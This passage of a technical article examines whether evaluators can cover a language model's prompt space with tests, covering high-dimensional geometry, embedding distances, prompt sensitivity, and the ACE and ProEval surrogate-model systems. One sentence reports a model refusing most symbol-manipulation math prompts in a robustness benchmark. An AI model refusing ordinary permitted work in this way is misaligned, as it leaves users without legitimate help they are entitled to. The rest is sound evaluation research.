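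A very smooth f could make up for a large h. With quasi-uniform tests, the earlier bound of order h^(t − d/2) shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension if f has t = d square-integrable derivatives. But in 512 dimensions the condition t > d/2 requires more than 256 derivatives, and an evaluator cannot check that a language model's success rate is that smooth.

### Why maximin and random designs become alike

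The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the d terms are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average distance grows like √(dμ) while its standard deviation stays near σ/(2√μ). The relative spread of distances is therefore about

σ/(2μ√d),

as Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives. For points whose coordinates follow a standard normal distribution, the relative spread is about 41% in 3 dimensions and 4% in 300. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, plotted 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions. Most were around 25 and none was below 20.

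This leaves a maximin design little room to improve on a random one. Suppose prompts are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in 512 dimensions. The maximin design for 1,024 tests puts one at each end of every axis, so the closest pair is 1.41 apart. With random tests, the closest pair is typically about 1.26 apart. The maximin design therefore improves the separation by 12%, whereas annealing improved it about seventeenfold in the triangle experiment. The distance from a typical prompt to its nearest test is about 1.31 with either design, compared with 1.41 with a single test.

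Real embeddings are less extreme because their coordinates are correlated and texts form clusters. Lopez Fune's experiments use only synthetic data. Nielsen and colleagues measured distances between the internal representations of five language models and found that the distances did not always concentrate.

They did generally find hubs, which are points that count among the nearest neighbours of many others. When distances concentrate, a point slightly closer than most to the average of the data is slightly closer to almost everything, so it becomes a hub without being similar to its neighbours. If one test prompt is a hub, a surrogate that relies on the nearest test will copy that prompt's result across much of the domain. Even where distances vary, the differences may be only weakly related to behaviour.

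### Tests in the corners

Maximin designs also tend to put tests on the boundary, as the two-test examples showed. Nogales Gómez and colleagues argue that some tests must lie there, because if none did, expanding the whole design slightly would increase the separation.

In high dimensions, the parts of the boundary farthest from the centre are poor places for tests. In a d-dimensional cube where every coordinate runs from −1 to 1, a typical input lies about √(d/3) from the centre and twice as far, about √(4d/3), from any given corner. In 50 dimensions, these distances are 4.1 and 8.2. If an engineer places 1,000 tests at random corners, the nearest one is still about 6.4 from a typical input, farther away than a single test at the centre would be.

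### Covering most of the domain

The covering radius depends on the input farthest from its nearest test, and in a cube that input is often a corner. A 50-dimensional cube has about 10^15 corners, but the regions around them contain very little of its volume. Zhigljavsky and Noonan (2020), in *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization*, therefore ask how large the balls around the tests must be to cover 90% of the cube. They advise designers not to try to cover the corners.

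The table gives this radius for cubes with coordinates from −1 to 1. The values for one central test come from their approximation formula, and the others from their numerical comparisons.

| Dimensions | One central test | 1,024 random tests in the whole cube | 1,024 random tests in a smaller central cube | 1,024 tests, best design compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.14 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
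| 20 | 2.90 | 2.33 | 2.21 | 2.13 |
| 50 | 4.40 | 4.52 | 3.97 | 3.95 |

In 50 dimensions, 1,024 random tests cover the cube less well than one test at the centre. Drawing them from a smaller cube, with coordinates between about −0.46 and 0.46, corrects this. The best of the designs compared places its tests on corners of an even smaller central cube. Compared with a single test, this design halves the radius in ten dimensions but reduces it by only 10% in 50.

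Leaving out a much smaller part of the cube also helps. *Efficient quantization and weak covering of high dimensional cubes* (Noonan and Zhigljavsky, 2020) studied a design that uses half the corners of a central cube with coordinates of ±1/2. In ten dimensions this takes 512 tests. According to *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (Zhigljavsky and Noonan, 2022), covering the whole cube with this design requires a radius of 2.12, but covering 99.9% of it requires only 1.35. As d grows, the ratio of the smaller radius to the larger tends to 1/√3, or about 0.58, for any fixed share below 100%. But the design needs 2^(d−1) tests, or more than 500 trillion in 50 dimensions.

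The error bound is still useful when the tests cover most inputs but not all. The version based on the nearest test applies to each input separately, so if 99.9% of inputs lie within 1.35 of a test, the bound for that distance holds for those inputs, and the remaining 0.1% have a weaker bound. An evaluator with a pool of prompts can compute the distance within which 99% of the prompts have a test, and report it alongside h.

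Formulas for very large N predict these distances poorly. Zhigljavsky and Noonan (2022) use one to choose a radius at which balls around 10,000 random tests should cover 90% of the cube. The share covered is well below 90% and drops quickly towards zero as the dimension rises.

### The intrinsic dimension of text

The strongest reply to the volume argument is that real prompts may occupy only a small part of the embedding space. A rolled-up sheet of paper is two-dimensional, although locating a point on it in a room takes three coordinates. The intrinsic dimension of the data, k, is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within the data, and the volume argument applies with k in place of d.

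Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated the intrinsic dimension k of embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Their estimator compares each text's distances to its two nearest neighbours; these distances become more similar as k rises. The estimates ranged from 11 to 81 for embeddings with up to 4,096 coordinates, and depended heavily on the instruction given to the encoder. One encoder's embeddings had an estimated k of 16 when the encoder was told to prepare texts for clustering and 81 when it was told to treat them as search queries.

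Other measurements give similar numbers. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) reports about 10 to 30 for 300-coordinate word embeddings, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports 5 to 38 for representations inside language models. Even variations on one text can spread in many directions. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) used language models to generate variations of medical texts, and for two of the models the estimates ranged from 4 to 32, depending on the model and its temperature. These figures are rough because estimates vary with the encoder and common estimators rest on different assumptions (*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, 2025).

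An intrinsic dimension of 11 needs far fewer tests than a dimension of 4,096, but it still takes at least 2,048 to reach h = 0.5 in a ball of radius 1. The minimum rises to 4.2 million at dimension 22 and about 2 × 10^24 at dimension 81.

If test inputs lie on a smooth surface of low dimension k, without edges, the work on embedded submanifolds mentioned earlier gives faster rates than the nearest-test bound. With a Matérn kernel of order α, the error bound still falls like h^α, but h can shrink like N^(−1/k) instead of N^(−1/d). Nobody has shown that prompts lie on such a surface.

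Straight-line distance can also be misleading if the surface is curved. *Design on Non-Convex Regions* (Pratola, 2006) considers water temperatures around Florida, where two places on opposite coasts are close on a map but far apart by sea. Measuring distance within the region solves this problem. An evaluator could approximate that distance by linking each prompt to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links along a path, but this requires a dense pool of prompts.

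### Covering a pool or a projection

An evaluator can always cover a finite pool of prompts, if necessary by running all of them. The volume argument then applies to the pool itself. If possible prompts fill a 22-dimensional ball of radius 1, some of them are at least 0.53 from every prompt in a pool of one million, so any set of tests chosen from that pool leaves a gap at least that large. To check for such gaps, an evaluator can collect new prompts from users and measure how far each one is from the nearest test.

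Another option is to project the embeddings onto a few dimensions and spread the tests there, as some surrogate models of AI systems do. For 1,000 tests, the lower limit on h is 0.42 in eight dimensions and 0.03 in two. To measure how much information this loses, Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only the first few coordinates of each embedding. For two large encoders, eight coordinates were almost as good as thousands for classifying texts, such as judging whether a review is positive. Clustering needed about 128. Search and sentence-similarity ratings got steadily worse as they removed coordinates. More sophisticated projections gave the same general pattern.

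Predicting success on a prompt may be more like search than classification, because changing one number in a word problem can turn an easy calculation into a hard one without changing the topic. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on one prompt and 30% on another, and the projection maps both to the same point, every surrogate built on that projection gives them the same prediction. That prediction is off by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of the prompts, however many tests the evaluator adds.

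### How many dimensions a budget can cover

We can estimate when the guarantee is informative by assuming a limit on how fast the success rate f changes. Suppose the domain is a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions and f changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, just enough to go from 0 to 1 across the ball. If every test gives a success rate of 0.5, the true rate at the input farthest from the tests, a distance h from the nearest one, could be as high as 0.5 + 0.5h or as low as 0.5 − 0.5h. So no surrogate can guarantee an error below 0.5h, and predicting the result of the nearest test achieves this bound. Without any tests, predicting 0.5 everywhere guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

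The evaluator needs h = 0.5 and at least 2^k tests to guarantee predictions to within 25 percentage points, and h = 0.2 and at least 5^k tests to guarantee them to within 10 points.

| Tests | Most dimensions for ±25 points | Most dimensions for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 8 |

These limits are optimistic because balls that cover a region have to overlap. To find a number of tests that is certain to be enough, we can keep adding tests more than h apart until no more fit. By the packing argument used for the triangle, there can be at most (1 + 2/h)^k of them. So 1,000 tests are certain to be enough for ±25 points in up to four dimensions and for ±10 points in up to two. Between four and nine dimensions, whether 1,000 tests are enough for ±25 points depends on how efficiently the balls can cover the domain.

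Even at 11 dimensions, the lowest estimate for text embeddings, 1,000 tests are too few. An evaluator would need even more if the success rate changes faster than we assumed, but may need far fewer if they know more about f. For example, if they know that the success rate is a linear function of k coordinates, k + 1 exact measurements at suitable points determine it everywhere, even when k is 512.

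## Whether nearby prompts produce similar behaviour

The bounds so far take the distance measure between inputs as given. An evaluator of language models has to choose that measure, and the fifth premise requires that prompts close together under it get similar results.

### Three ways to measure distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Embedding distance is the distance between the vectors that an encoder computes for two texts. An evaluator can also describe each prompt by attributes such as topic, language and length, and measure the distance between those descriptions.

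The distance measure affects which two of these three prompts a maximin design selects: "Is 91 a prime number?", "Is 97 a prime number?" and "Tell me whether ninety-one is prime." The first two are one edit apart, and each is the same number of edits from the third, at least 15. A maximin pair chosen by edit distance therefore contains the third prompt and either of the others, so both prompts may be about 91. If the only attribute is the number being tested, the two prompts about 91 are at distance zero, and every maximin pair includes the prompt about 97. If the attributes are topic and language, all three prompts are at distance zero from each other. If distance is measured between embeddings, the selection depends on the encoder.

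Attributes also need weights. If switching from English to Swahili counts as a distance of 1 and doubling the length counts as 0.1, a maximin suite will mostly spread its tests across languages. In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) have a language model choose the attributes. The model proposes properties likely to affect performance and rates each prompt on them from 0 to 1. The ratings were stable, as fewer than 4% of the values had a standard deviation above 0.05 when the model repeated them.

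Which prompts are neighbours can also depend on the embedding. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) replaced a standard text encoder with the internal state of a small language model partway through processing the prompt. Each prompt's nearest neighbours in other benchmarks then shared its answer format (multiple choice or free text) much more often.

### Prompts as a discrete domain

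Most positions in an embedding space correspond to no text, so Lin and colleagues have a language model write a prompt with the attribute values they want, rate the result, and revise it to bring the rated values closer to those they wanted. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) avoids the problem by choosing from a finite list that a language model generated in advance.

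A text belongs to the domain if it passes a test for being a sensible prompt. Random strings of tokens almost never pass, so rejection sampling is impractical, and evaluators usually generate plausible prompts and filter them. Afkanpour and colleagues, for example, use a second language-model pass to remove mathematics tasks with a wrong or missing reference solution. This filter plays the same role as the membership check in simulated annealing. If a filter accepts misspelled prompts, the domain contains many near-copies of each question, and a guarantee for the whole domain has to cover them all.

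### What a finite domain does to the error bound

Discreteness alone does not defeat the error bound. Suppose the domain is a pool of n prompts at different positions, K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between them, and the vector f lists the model's success rates. For a strictly positive definite kernel, K has an inverse, so the weights K⁻¹f give a sum of bumps that equals f at every prompt. Every function on the pool therefore belongs to the native space, with

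‖f‖² = fᵀK⁻¹f.

The norm is finite, so the bound holds, but the norm may be so large that the bound is useless. The two steps behind the error bound, the reproducing property and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, also limit how much f can differ between two prompts x and x′:

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |⟨f, K_x − K_x′⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖K_x − K_x′‖.

If K(x, x) = 1 for every x, the last factor equals √(2 − 2K(x, x′)). Hence

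‖f‖ ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)| / √(2 − 2K(x, x′)).

Under the Gaussian kernel exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between prompts and ℓ is the lengthscale, two prompts 0.1 lengthscales apart have a correlation of 0.995. If the model always passes one and always fails the other, the norm is at least 1/√0.00998, or about 10. The exponential kernel exp(−r/ℓ) allows sharper changes, so the minimum norm is lower.

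| Distance between the prompts, in lengthscales | Smallest norm, Gaussian kernel | Smallest norm, exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.1 |

With a norm of 10, guaranteeing every prediction to within 0.1 requires a power function of at most 0.01. If the evaluator uses the nearest-test bound, every prompt must be within 0.01 lengthscales of a test. The two prompts in the example are 0.1 lengthscales apart, so testing one is not enough for this bound to guarantee that accuracy on the other.

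An evaluator can run this check on existing results by computing the ratio for every pair of prompts and taking the largest. Subtracting a constant, such as the average score, from f doesn't lower the result, because the differences stay the same. The norm of the interpolant gives a lower limit at least as high, but the pairwise check also identifies the prompts responsible. Noise can inflate the ratio, so the evaluator should rerun the pairs with the largest ratios before relying on the result. If one prompt passes seven runs out of ten and its neighbour passes five, the difference of 0.2 in pass rate is smaller than its standard error of 0.21.

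Shortening the lengthscale reduces the required norm, but covering the domain then takes many more tests. If the evaluator makes the lengthscale ten times shorter, the two prompts are a full lengthscale apart and require a norm of only 1.1, but each test gives information about a region only a tenth as wide.

### Negation and changed numbers

Embeddings often place sentences with opposite meanings close together. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grant funding, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98. For unit-length vectors, these are distances of 0.28 and 0.20, so a maximin design would treat the harmless rewording as a bigger change than the negation.

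*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose embeddings fail a simple test of whether they separate a sentence from its negation. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), negation misled embedding models in 29% of cases, while replacing a word with a more general one misled them in about 9%. Additional training can reduce the problem, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes an encoder to do this.

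But prompts with opposite meanings can have the same value of f, because f measures whether the model succeeds, not what it answers. A model that handles negation well gets both versions right. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edited the logical operators in reasoning problems and found no systematic effect on the models' performance, although some problems changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

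*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes an edit that changes exactly one number in a word problem, often by only 1 or 2. A model that has memorised the original answer may repeat it and fail, while a model that works through the problem should succeed on both versions. An encoder that reads only the prompts gives the same distance between them for both models, so it cannot show that f drops sharply for the first model and stays level for the second.

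The way a number is changed also affects accuracy. When *NumPert* (2025) hid the numbers in factual claims and asked models whether the claims were true, models given no worked examples were at most 26% accurate, because they often treated the gap as a placeholder and answered "true". Replacing exact numbers with approximate ones raised accuracy for several models.

### Wording and format

Changing a prompt without changing its question can also affect the result. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between worked examples in prompts for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy varied by 18 to 29 percentage points for three small open models. For GPT-4o, a larger and now old model, it ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. *Prompt-agnostic Language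 Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a gap of 76 points between equivalent formats, and a study of 20 models in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the grader. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one benchmark, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under a rigid scoring rule, but only 0.005 when a second language model judged whether each answer was correct. Since f combines the model with its grader, an evaluator can sometimes make f much smoother by improving the grader.

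Some differences remained even with better grading. When people graded the answers to a sample of questions from six benchmarks, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 52%.

More recent models often have stable average accuracy, but their accuracy on individual questions still changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without, and corrected their measures of per-question change for sampling noise. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but by 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.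 Gains on other questions offset most of the losses.

The affected questions also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00. A distance computed from the text alone is the same for every model, so it can't predict which questions will be affected for a particular model. These models ran with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning partly reduced the instability.

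The type of change also matters. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), 13 ways of reformatting mathematics problems reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.4 by only 3% on average and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52% because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A refusal rule can make f drop abruptly from normal accuracy to zero. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points in its reasoning mode. The drop was largest on grade-school word problems and smallest on yes-or-no reading questions.

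Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation. They compare the internal vectors that a model computes for two prompts with the same meaning. To a first approximation, the difference in the log probability of the correct next token is at most

(size of the gradient) × (distance between the vectors).

The structure is the same as in the norm inequality, with the gradient in place of the norm. In a small Llama model, the distance between the vectors for equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier trained for comparison tended to bring inputs of the same class closer together. Forcing the two prompts' vectors to coincide at one layer made the language model less sensitive to wording. All the language models tested had at most four billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for much larger ones.

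### Do neighbours in a benchmark behave alike?

These experiments look for changes that cause trouble, but an evaluator choosing prompts from a pool also needs to know how similarly models behave on ordinary neighbouring prompts. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, tested this with the results of 66 models on GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics).

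They used six encoders and three distance measures to select subsets in which no two prompts were close. They then paired each discarded prompt with the nearest one they had kept, and measured a prompt's difficulty by the share of the 66 models that solved it. At one of their milder selection thresholds, the correlation between the difficulties of paired prompts was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.00 for random pairs.

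With a correlation of 0.21, the best linear prediction from the neighbour's difficulty reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 2%. A kernel fitted to these difficulties would have to give similarly low correlations at this distance, so a single nearest test would leave almost all the original uncertainty. Predictions that combine many tests could do better.

Some of the similarity came from shared subject matter, since random pairs from the same category had correlations of 0.09 to 0.11. To test whether closeness added to this, Kjorvezir and colleagues kept each discarded prompt but replaced its neighbour with a random prompt of the same category and nearly the same difficulty. They counted how often a model got both prompts right or both wrong.

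| Benchmark | Correlation of difficulty, neighbours | Same result, neighbours | Same result, matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.17 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.10 | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.21 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| IFEval | 0.10 | – | – |

Neighbours were no more interchangeable than the matched controls. IFEval has no controls because it has no category labels. The embedding can still give an evaluator a little information about a new prompt's unknown difficulty. On Omni-MATH, neighbours' official difficulty ratings, which don't depend on any model's results, correlated at 0.44. The experiment doesn't cover the closest possible pairs, because a discarded prompt's nearest kept prompt may be some distance away.

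Kjorvezir and colleagues also correlated the closeness of every pair of prompts with how much more often models got the same result on both than the prompts' difficulties would predict. The correlations were 0.07 to 0.23 on MMLU-Pro, depending on the encoder and distance, and mostly below 0.1 elsewhere. The stronger correlations on MMLU-Pro, but few of the others, fall in the range where farthest-point sampling reduced the largest errors in Climaco and Garcke's molecule experiments. This comparison is rough because the two studies measure behaviour differently, but it suggests that spreading prompts might reduce the largest errors on MMLU-Pro with a good encoder and is less likely to do so on the other three benchmarks.

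*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025), which studies how to choose the model that answers each prompt, reports a much stronger relation. For each pair of prompts, it measures how closely the models' scores on one follow their scores on the other. This agreement falls as embedding distance grows, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88 on two benchmarks. However, the analysis groups pairs into bins by distance before calculating the correlation, which averages out the variation between pairs. A correlation of only −0.1 across individual pairs would strengthen to about −0.95 if each bin averaged 1,000 independent pairs. Binned results can show a trend, but the error bound requires a limit on the difference for every pair. Evaluators who use this check should therefore calculate the correlation without bins.

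Torti and colleagues also found that closeness between prompts predicted topic better than difficulty. On RouterBench, a collection of seven benchmarks, 95.5% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own benchmark, compared with 30% of random prompts. But within a topic, a prompt's ten nearest neighbours were only 4% closer to it in difficulty than random prompts were. On another collection, they were 25% closer, possibly because the embedding separated subgroups that the topic labels missed.

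Neighbours were least useful for unfamiliar kinds of prompt. When Torti and colleagues excluded a prompt's own benchmark, choosing a model by its results on the 100 nearest neighbours scored 0.6615 on a measure that combines accuracy and cost, compared with 0.6618 for always using the best single model. Measuring distance with the language model's internal state raised the neighbour method's score to 0.7007, so a better distance measure can make neighbours more informative.

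Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, suggest that the prompt alone may not contain enough information to choose the right model for it. They compared 21 routing methods using six encoders and concluded that the methods mainly learn which models are best overall, not which will answer a particular prompt correctly. Combining about ten times more training data with larger encoders and fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points. The best methods were 10 to 30 points less accurate than a perfect choice of model for each prompt.

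### Averaging over topics or wordings

An evaluator can replace f with a smoother function by averaging over many prompts. Afkanpour and colleagues do this for mathematics, where each input is a topic, such as integration by parts, and its score is the average over about 109 tasks. They assume this score varies smoothly between topics. Lin and colleagues likewise expect small changes in a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, to change the model's average performance gradually.

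Averaging smooths out differences between prompts when those differences are unrelated. Suppose the success rates of prompts within each topic have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average over 109 unrelated prompts then has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the averages for two neighbouring topics with the same underlying success rate would typically differ by about 0.04. If the topics are 0.1 lengthscales apart, a function that fits this difference must have a norm of at least 0.4 under the Gaussian kernel. The minimum is 10 for two individual prompts at the same distance when one always passes and the other always fails.

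Averaging over prompts doesn't help when a change affects them all in the same way. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 46 points between separators even though it was averaged over MMLU, because every prompt in a given run used the same separator. Varying the format within the set addresses this. Across the 30 separators, GPT-4o's accuracy had a mean of 69.3% and a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so an average over 30 randomly chosen separators of this kind would have a standard error of 1.6 points.

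An evaluator who planned to run one prompt ten times can instead run ten random paraphrases once each. The number of runs and the upper limit on the standard error stay the same, but the result now estimates the success rate over the different ways a user might ask the question.

Averaging over topics takes more runs. With about 109 tasks per topic, 1,000 runs cover only nine topics. The surrogate also predicts only averages. A topic score of 80% could mean that the model succeeds 80% of the time on every prompt, or that it always fails on a fifth of them and always succeeds on the rest. An evaluator looking for failures needs to tell these cases apart, which the average doesn't allow.

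## Surrogate models fitted to the behaviour of AI systems

Evaluators have already fitted Gaussian processes to the behaviour of language models. Two working systems, ACE and ProEval, choose tests using the surrogate's uncertainty rather than distance alone. Their results show how much the choice of kernel and the choice of tests each matter.

### ACE: predicting scores by topic

Researchers at the Vector Institute built ACE (Active learning for Capability Evaluation) to estimate a model's scores on many narrow mathematical capabilities, such as integral calculus or matrix inversion, without testing every one. An encoder turns each capability's name, area and description into a vector. ACE then places the vectors on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but distorts longer distances. A Gaussian process predicts the scores from positions on the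 map.

With only two dimensions, a few dozen tests can cover the map with only small gaps between them, so the fourth premise is easy to meet. The fifth is harder to meet. The ten algebra scores for o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, range from 0.50 on exponential and logarithmic equations to 0.97 on abstract algebra. Scores also differ between models in ways the map can't show. On symmetric polynomials, o3-mini scored 0.96 and o1-mini scored 0.01, although the capability has the same position on the map for both.

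ACE's developers compared two rules for choosing the next capability. One picks the capability with the highest predictive variance. This favours isolated capabilities when the kernel decreases with distance, much as farthest-point sampling does. The other picks the capability whose score would most reduce the average variance over the remaining candidates, so it favours capabilities with many neighbours.

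The developers split 78 capabilities in half, choosing tests from one half and checking predictions on the other. They started with two random capabilities and added more using each rule. For o3-mini, the two rules reduced the prediction error at about the same rate, although the second reduced the predicted variance faster. Results for other models were similar. On an artificial wavy function, the second rule also reduced the error faster. This comparison doesn't show whether either rule is better than choosing capabilities at random.

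ACE's developers report that it comes within 0.01 root-mean-square error of exhaustive evaluation after scoring fewer than half the capabilities. This figure is probably the difference between ACE's prediction error at that point and its prediction error after scoring every capability. It can hardly be the typical error on an unscored capability, because a score of 0.8 averaged over 109 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04. The result suggests that scoring more capabilities would barely improve the predictions, but they could still be poor.

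ACE's averages may also be less smooth than they seem. Its developers inspected 180 tasks by hand and found that many tasks within a capability were alike. The earlier calculation, in which averaging 109 tasks cut a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.03, assumed the tasks were unrelated. If the correlation between them is just 0.1, the standard deviation falls only to 0.10.

### ProEval: three kernels for prompts

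In ProEval, from Google DeepMind, the function f gives the target model's tendency to fail on each prompt. Each graded answer is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Huang and colleagues tried three ways to relate prompts to each other.

The first applies a Matérn kernel to raw embeddings from a fixed encoder.

The second uses tuned embeddings, in which a small neural network transforms each vector before the kernel measures distance. Huang and colleagues train the network to maximize the likelihood of other models' past results, so two prompts with similar wording can be far apart if models behave differently on them.

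The third ignores the text and uses other models' scores. Suppose m earlier models have answered every prompt, and let y_i(x) be 1 if model i failed prompt x. With ȳ(x) as the share of models that failed it, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = Σ_i (y_i(x) − ȳ(x)) · (y_i(x′) − ȳ(x′)) / (m − 1).

This is the covariance of the two prompts' results across models. Suppose the first two of five models fail prompts A and B, while the third and fourth fail prompt C. Then K(A, B) = 0.3 and K(A, C) = −0.2. If a new model fails A, the surrogate raises its predicted failure rate on B and lowers it on C. A Matérn kernel couldn't lower the prediction for C here because its values are always positive.

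The score kernel also avoids the problem of high dimension. Its predictions equal the earlier models' average result plus a weighted combination of their deviations from that average. With 15 earlier models, these combinations span at most 14 dimensions, however many prompts there are. A few tests can therefore determine the whole prediction, if the new model behaves like a combination of the old ones.

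That condition is a serious problem for anyone looking for new kinds of failure. If every earlier model passed a prompt, all of that prompt's kernel values are zero. The surrogate then predicts success on that prompt with no uncertainty, and no result on any other prompt can change the prediction.

Earlier models that behave differently from the target can also make the surrogate less accurate. Huang and colleagues found that a badly chosen pair of models could raise the estimation error by a factor of up to 100. ProEval therefore groups models by their past results and uses only those in the target's group. If that group has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. Huang and colleagues prove an error bound for the score kernel, but it is informative only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of prompts. Their experiments included 16 models in total.

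### A fixed design chosen by the kernel

To estimate the average failure rate, ProEval picks the prompt that most reduces the variance of that average. For a candidate x, the reduction is

c(x)² / (v(x) + σ²),

where v(x) is the current variance of f(x), σ² is the noise variance, and c(x) is the average covariance between f(x) and the values of f at all prompts. The target's answers don't appear in this formula. Once the kernel and noise variance are set, an evaluator can therefore list all the tests in advance and run them in parallel. As with a maximin suite, the result is a fixed design.

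ProEval's rule and farthest-point sampling treat unusual prompts differently. Suppose a pool has nine similar prompts, whose scores have correlations of 0.9 with each other, and one prompt whose score is unrelated to the rest. All ten scores are equally uncertain, and there is no noise. At first, testing one of the nine reduces the variance of the average 67 times as much as testing the outlier. ProEval's rule selects three of the similar prompts before the outlier, whereas farthest-point sampling includes the outlier in its first two tests. ProEval's rule suits an evaluator who wants the average score, because the outlier makes up only a tenth of the pool.

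### Results with 1% of the prompts

Huang and colleagues tested 1% of the prompts in each of nine datasets and estimated the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The table gives the absolute error of the estimate for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps, and the average of the published errors across all nine datasets.

| Surrogate | StrategyQA, random prompts | StrategyQA, chosen prompts | Nine datasets, random prompts | Nine datasets, chosen prompts |
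|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 0.062 | – | 0.067 | – |
| Raw embeddings | 0.139 | 0.128 | 0.092 | 0.106 |
| Tuned embeddings | 0.064 | 0.022 | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| Other models' scores | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.015 |

On StrategyQA, the surrogate with raw embeddings had about twice the error of a plain average of random prompts, while the surrogate with other models' scores had less than a fifth of the plain average's error. Most of this gain came from the kernel and the earlier results, since the surrogate's error was already down to 0.015 with randomly chosen prompts.

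Choosing prompts by variance helped more when the kernel was better. It beat random selection on four of the nine datasets when the kernel used raw embeddings, five when it used tuned embeddings and seven when it used other models' scores. This makes sense because selection by variance relies on the kernel to identify which prompts are informative about the others. If the kernel is wrong, this method can choose an unrepresentative set, a risk that random selection limits.

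The evidence on chosen prompts is weaker than that on random ones because the random results average five runs, whereas each chosen design gives a single estimate, which can be close to the truth by luck. Huang and colleagues also report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer tests than competing methods to reach an error of 1%, but an estimate can reach that error by chance and then move away again.

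With so few tests, the surrogate's error depends heavily on its starting guess. In one variant with raw embeddings, Huang and colleagues treated the benchmark as new and started from a failure rate of 0.5 for every prompt instead of using other models' results. The error fell from 0.177 to 0.016 on GQA, a set of questions about images, and from 0.125 to 0.003 on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot messages. The variance rule doesn't use the starting guess, so with the same kernel settings it would have chosen the same prompts. The poor results with raw embeddings may therefore be due as much to the starting guess as to which prompts were tested.

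Tuning the embeddings didn't help overall on new benchmarks. The average error over the nine datasets was 0.073 with tuned embeddings and 0.071 with raw ones. The score kernel did clearly better, but it requires other models' results on the same prompts.

Using the target's written reasoning can also improve the distance. Huang and colleagues combined the embedding of each question with an embedding of this reasoning, which reduced the error on six of seven datasets. On StrategyQA, the error fell from 0.128 to 0.071. But the evaluator has to run the target to get its reasoning, so this method mainly reduces the amount of grading.

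All these errors concern the average score, so the results don't test the prompt-by-prompt guarantee that motivates maximin designs.

### Finding failures with the same surrogate

To find failures, ProEval first keeps the prompts whose predicted failure score, adjusted for uncertainty, is above a threshold. It then tests the most uncertain of these. Each answer changes the predictions, so the evaluator can't fix this design in advance.

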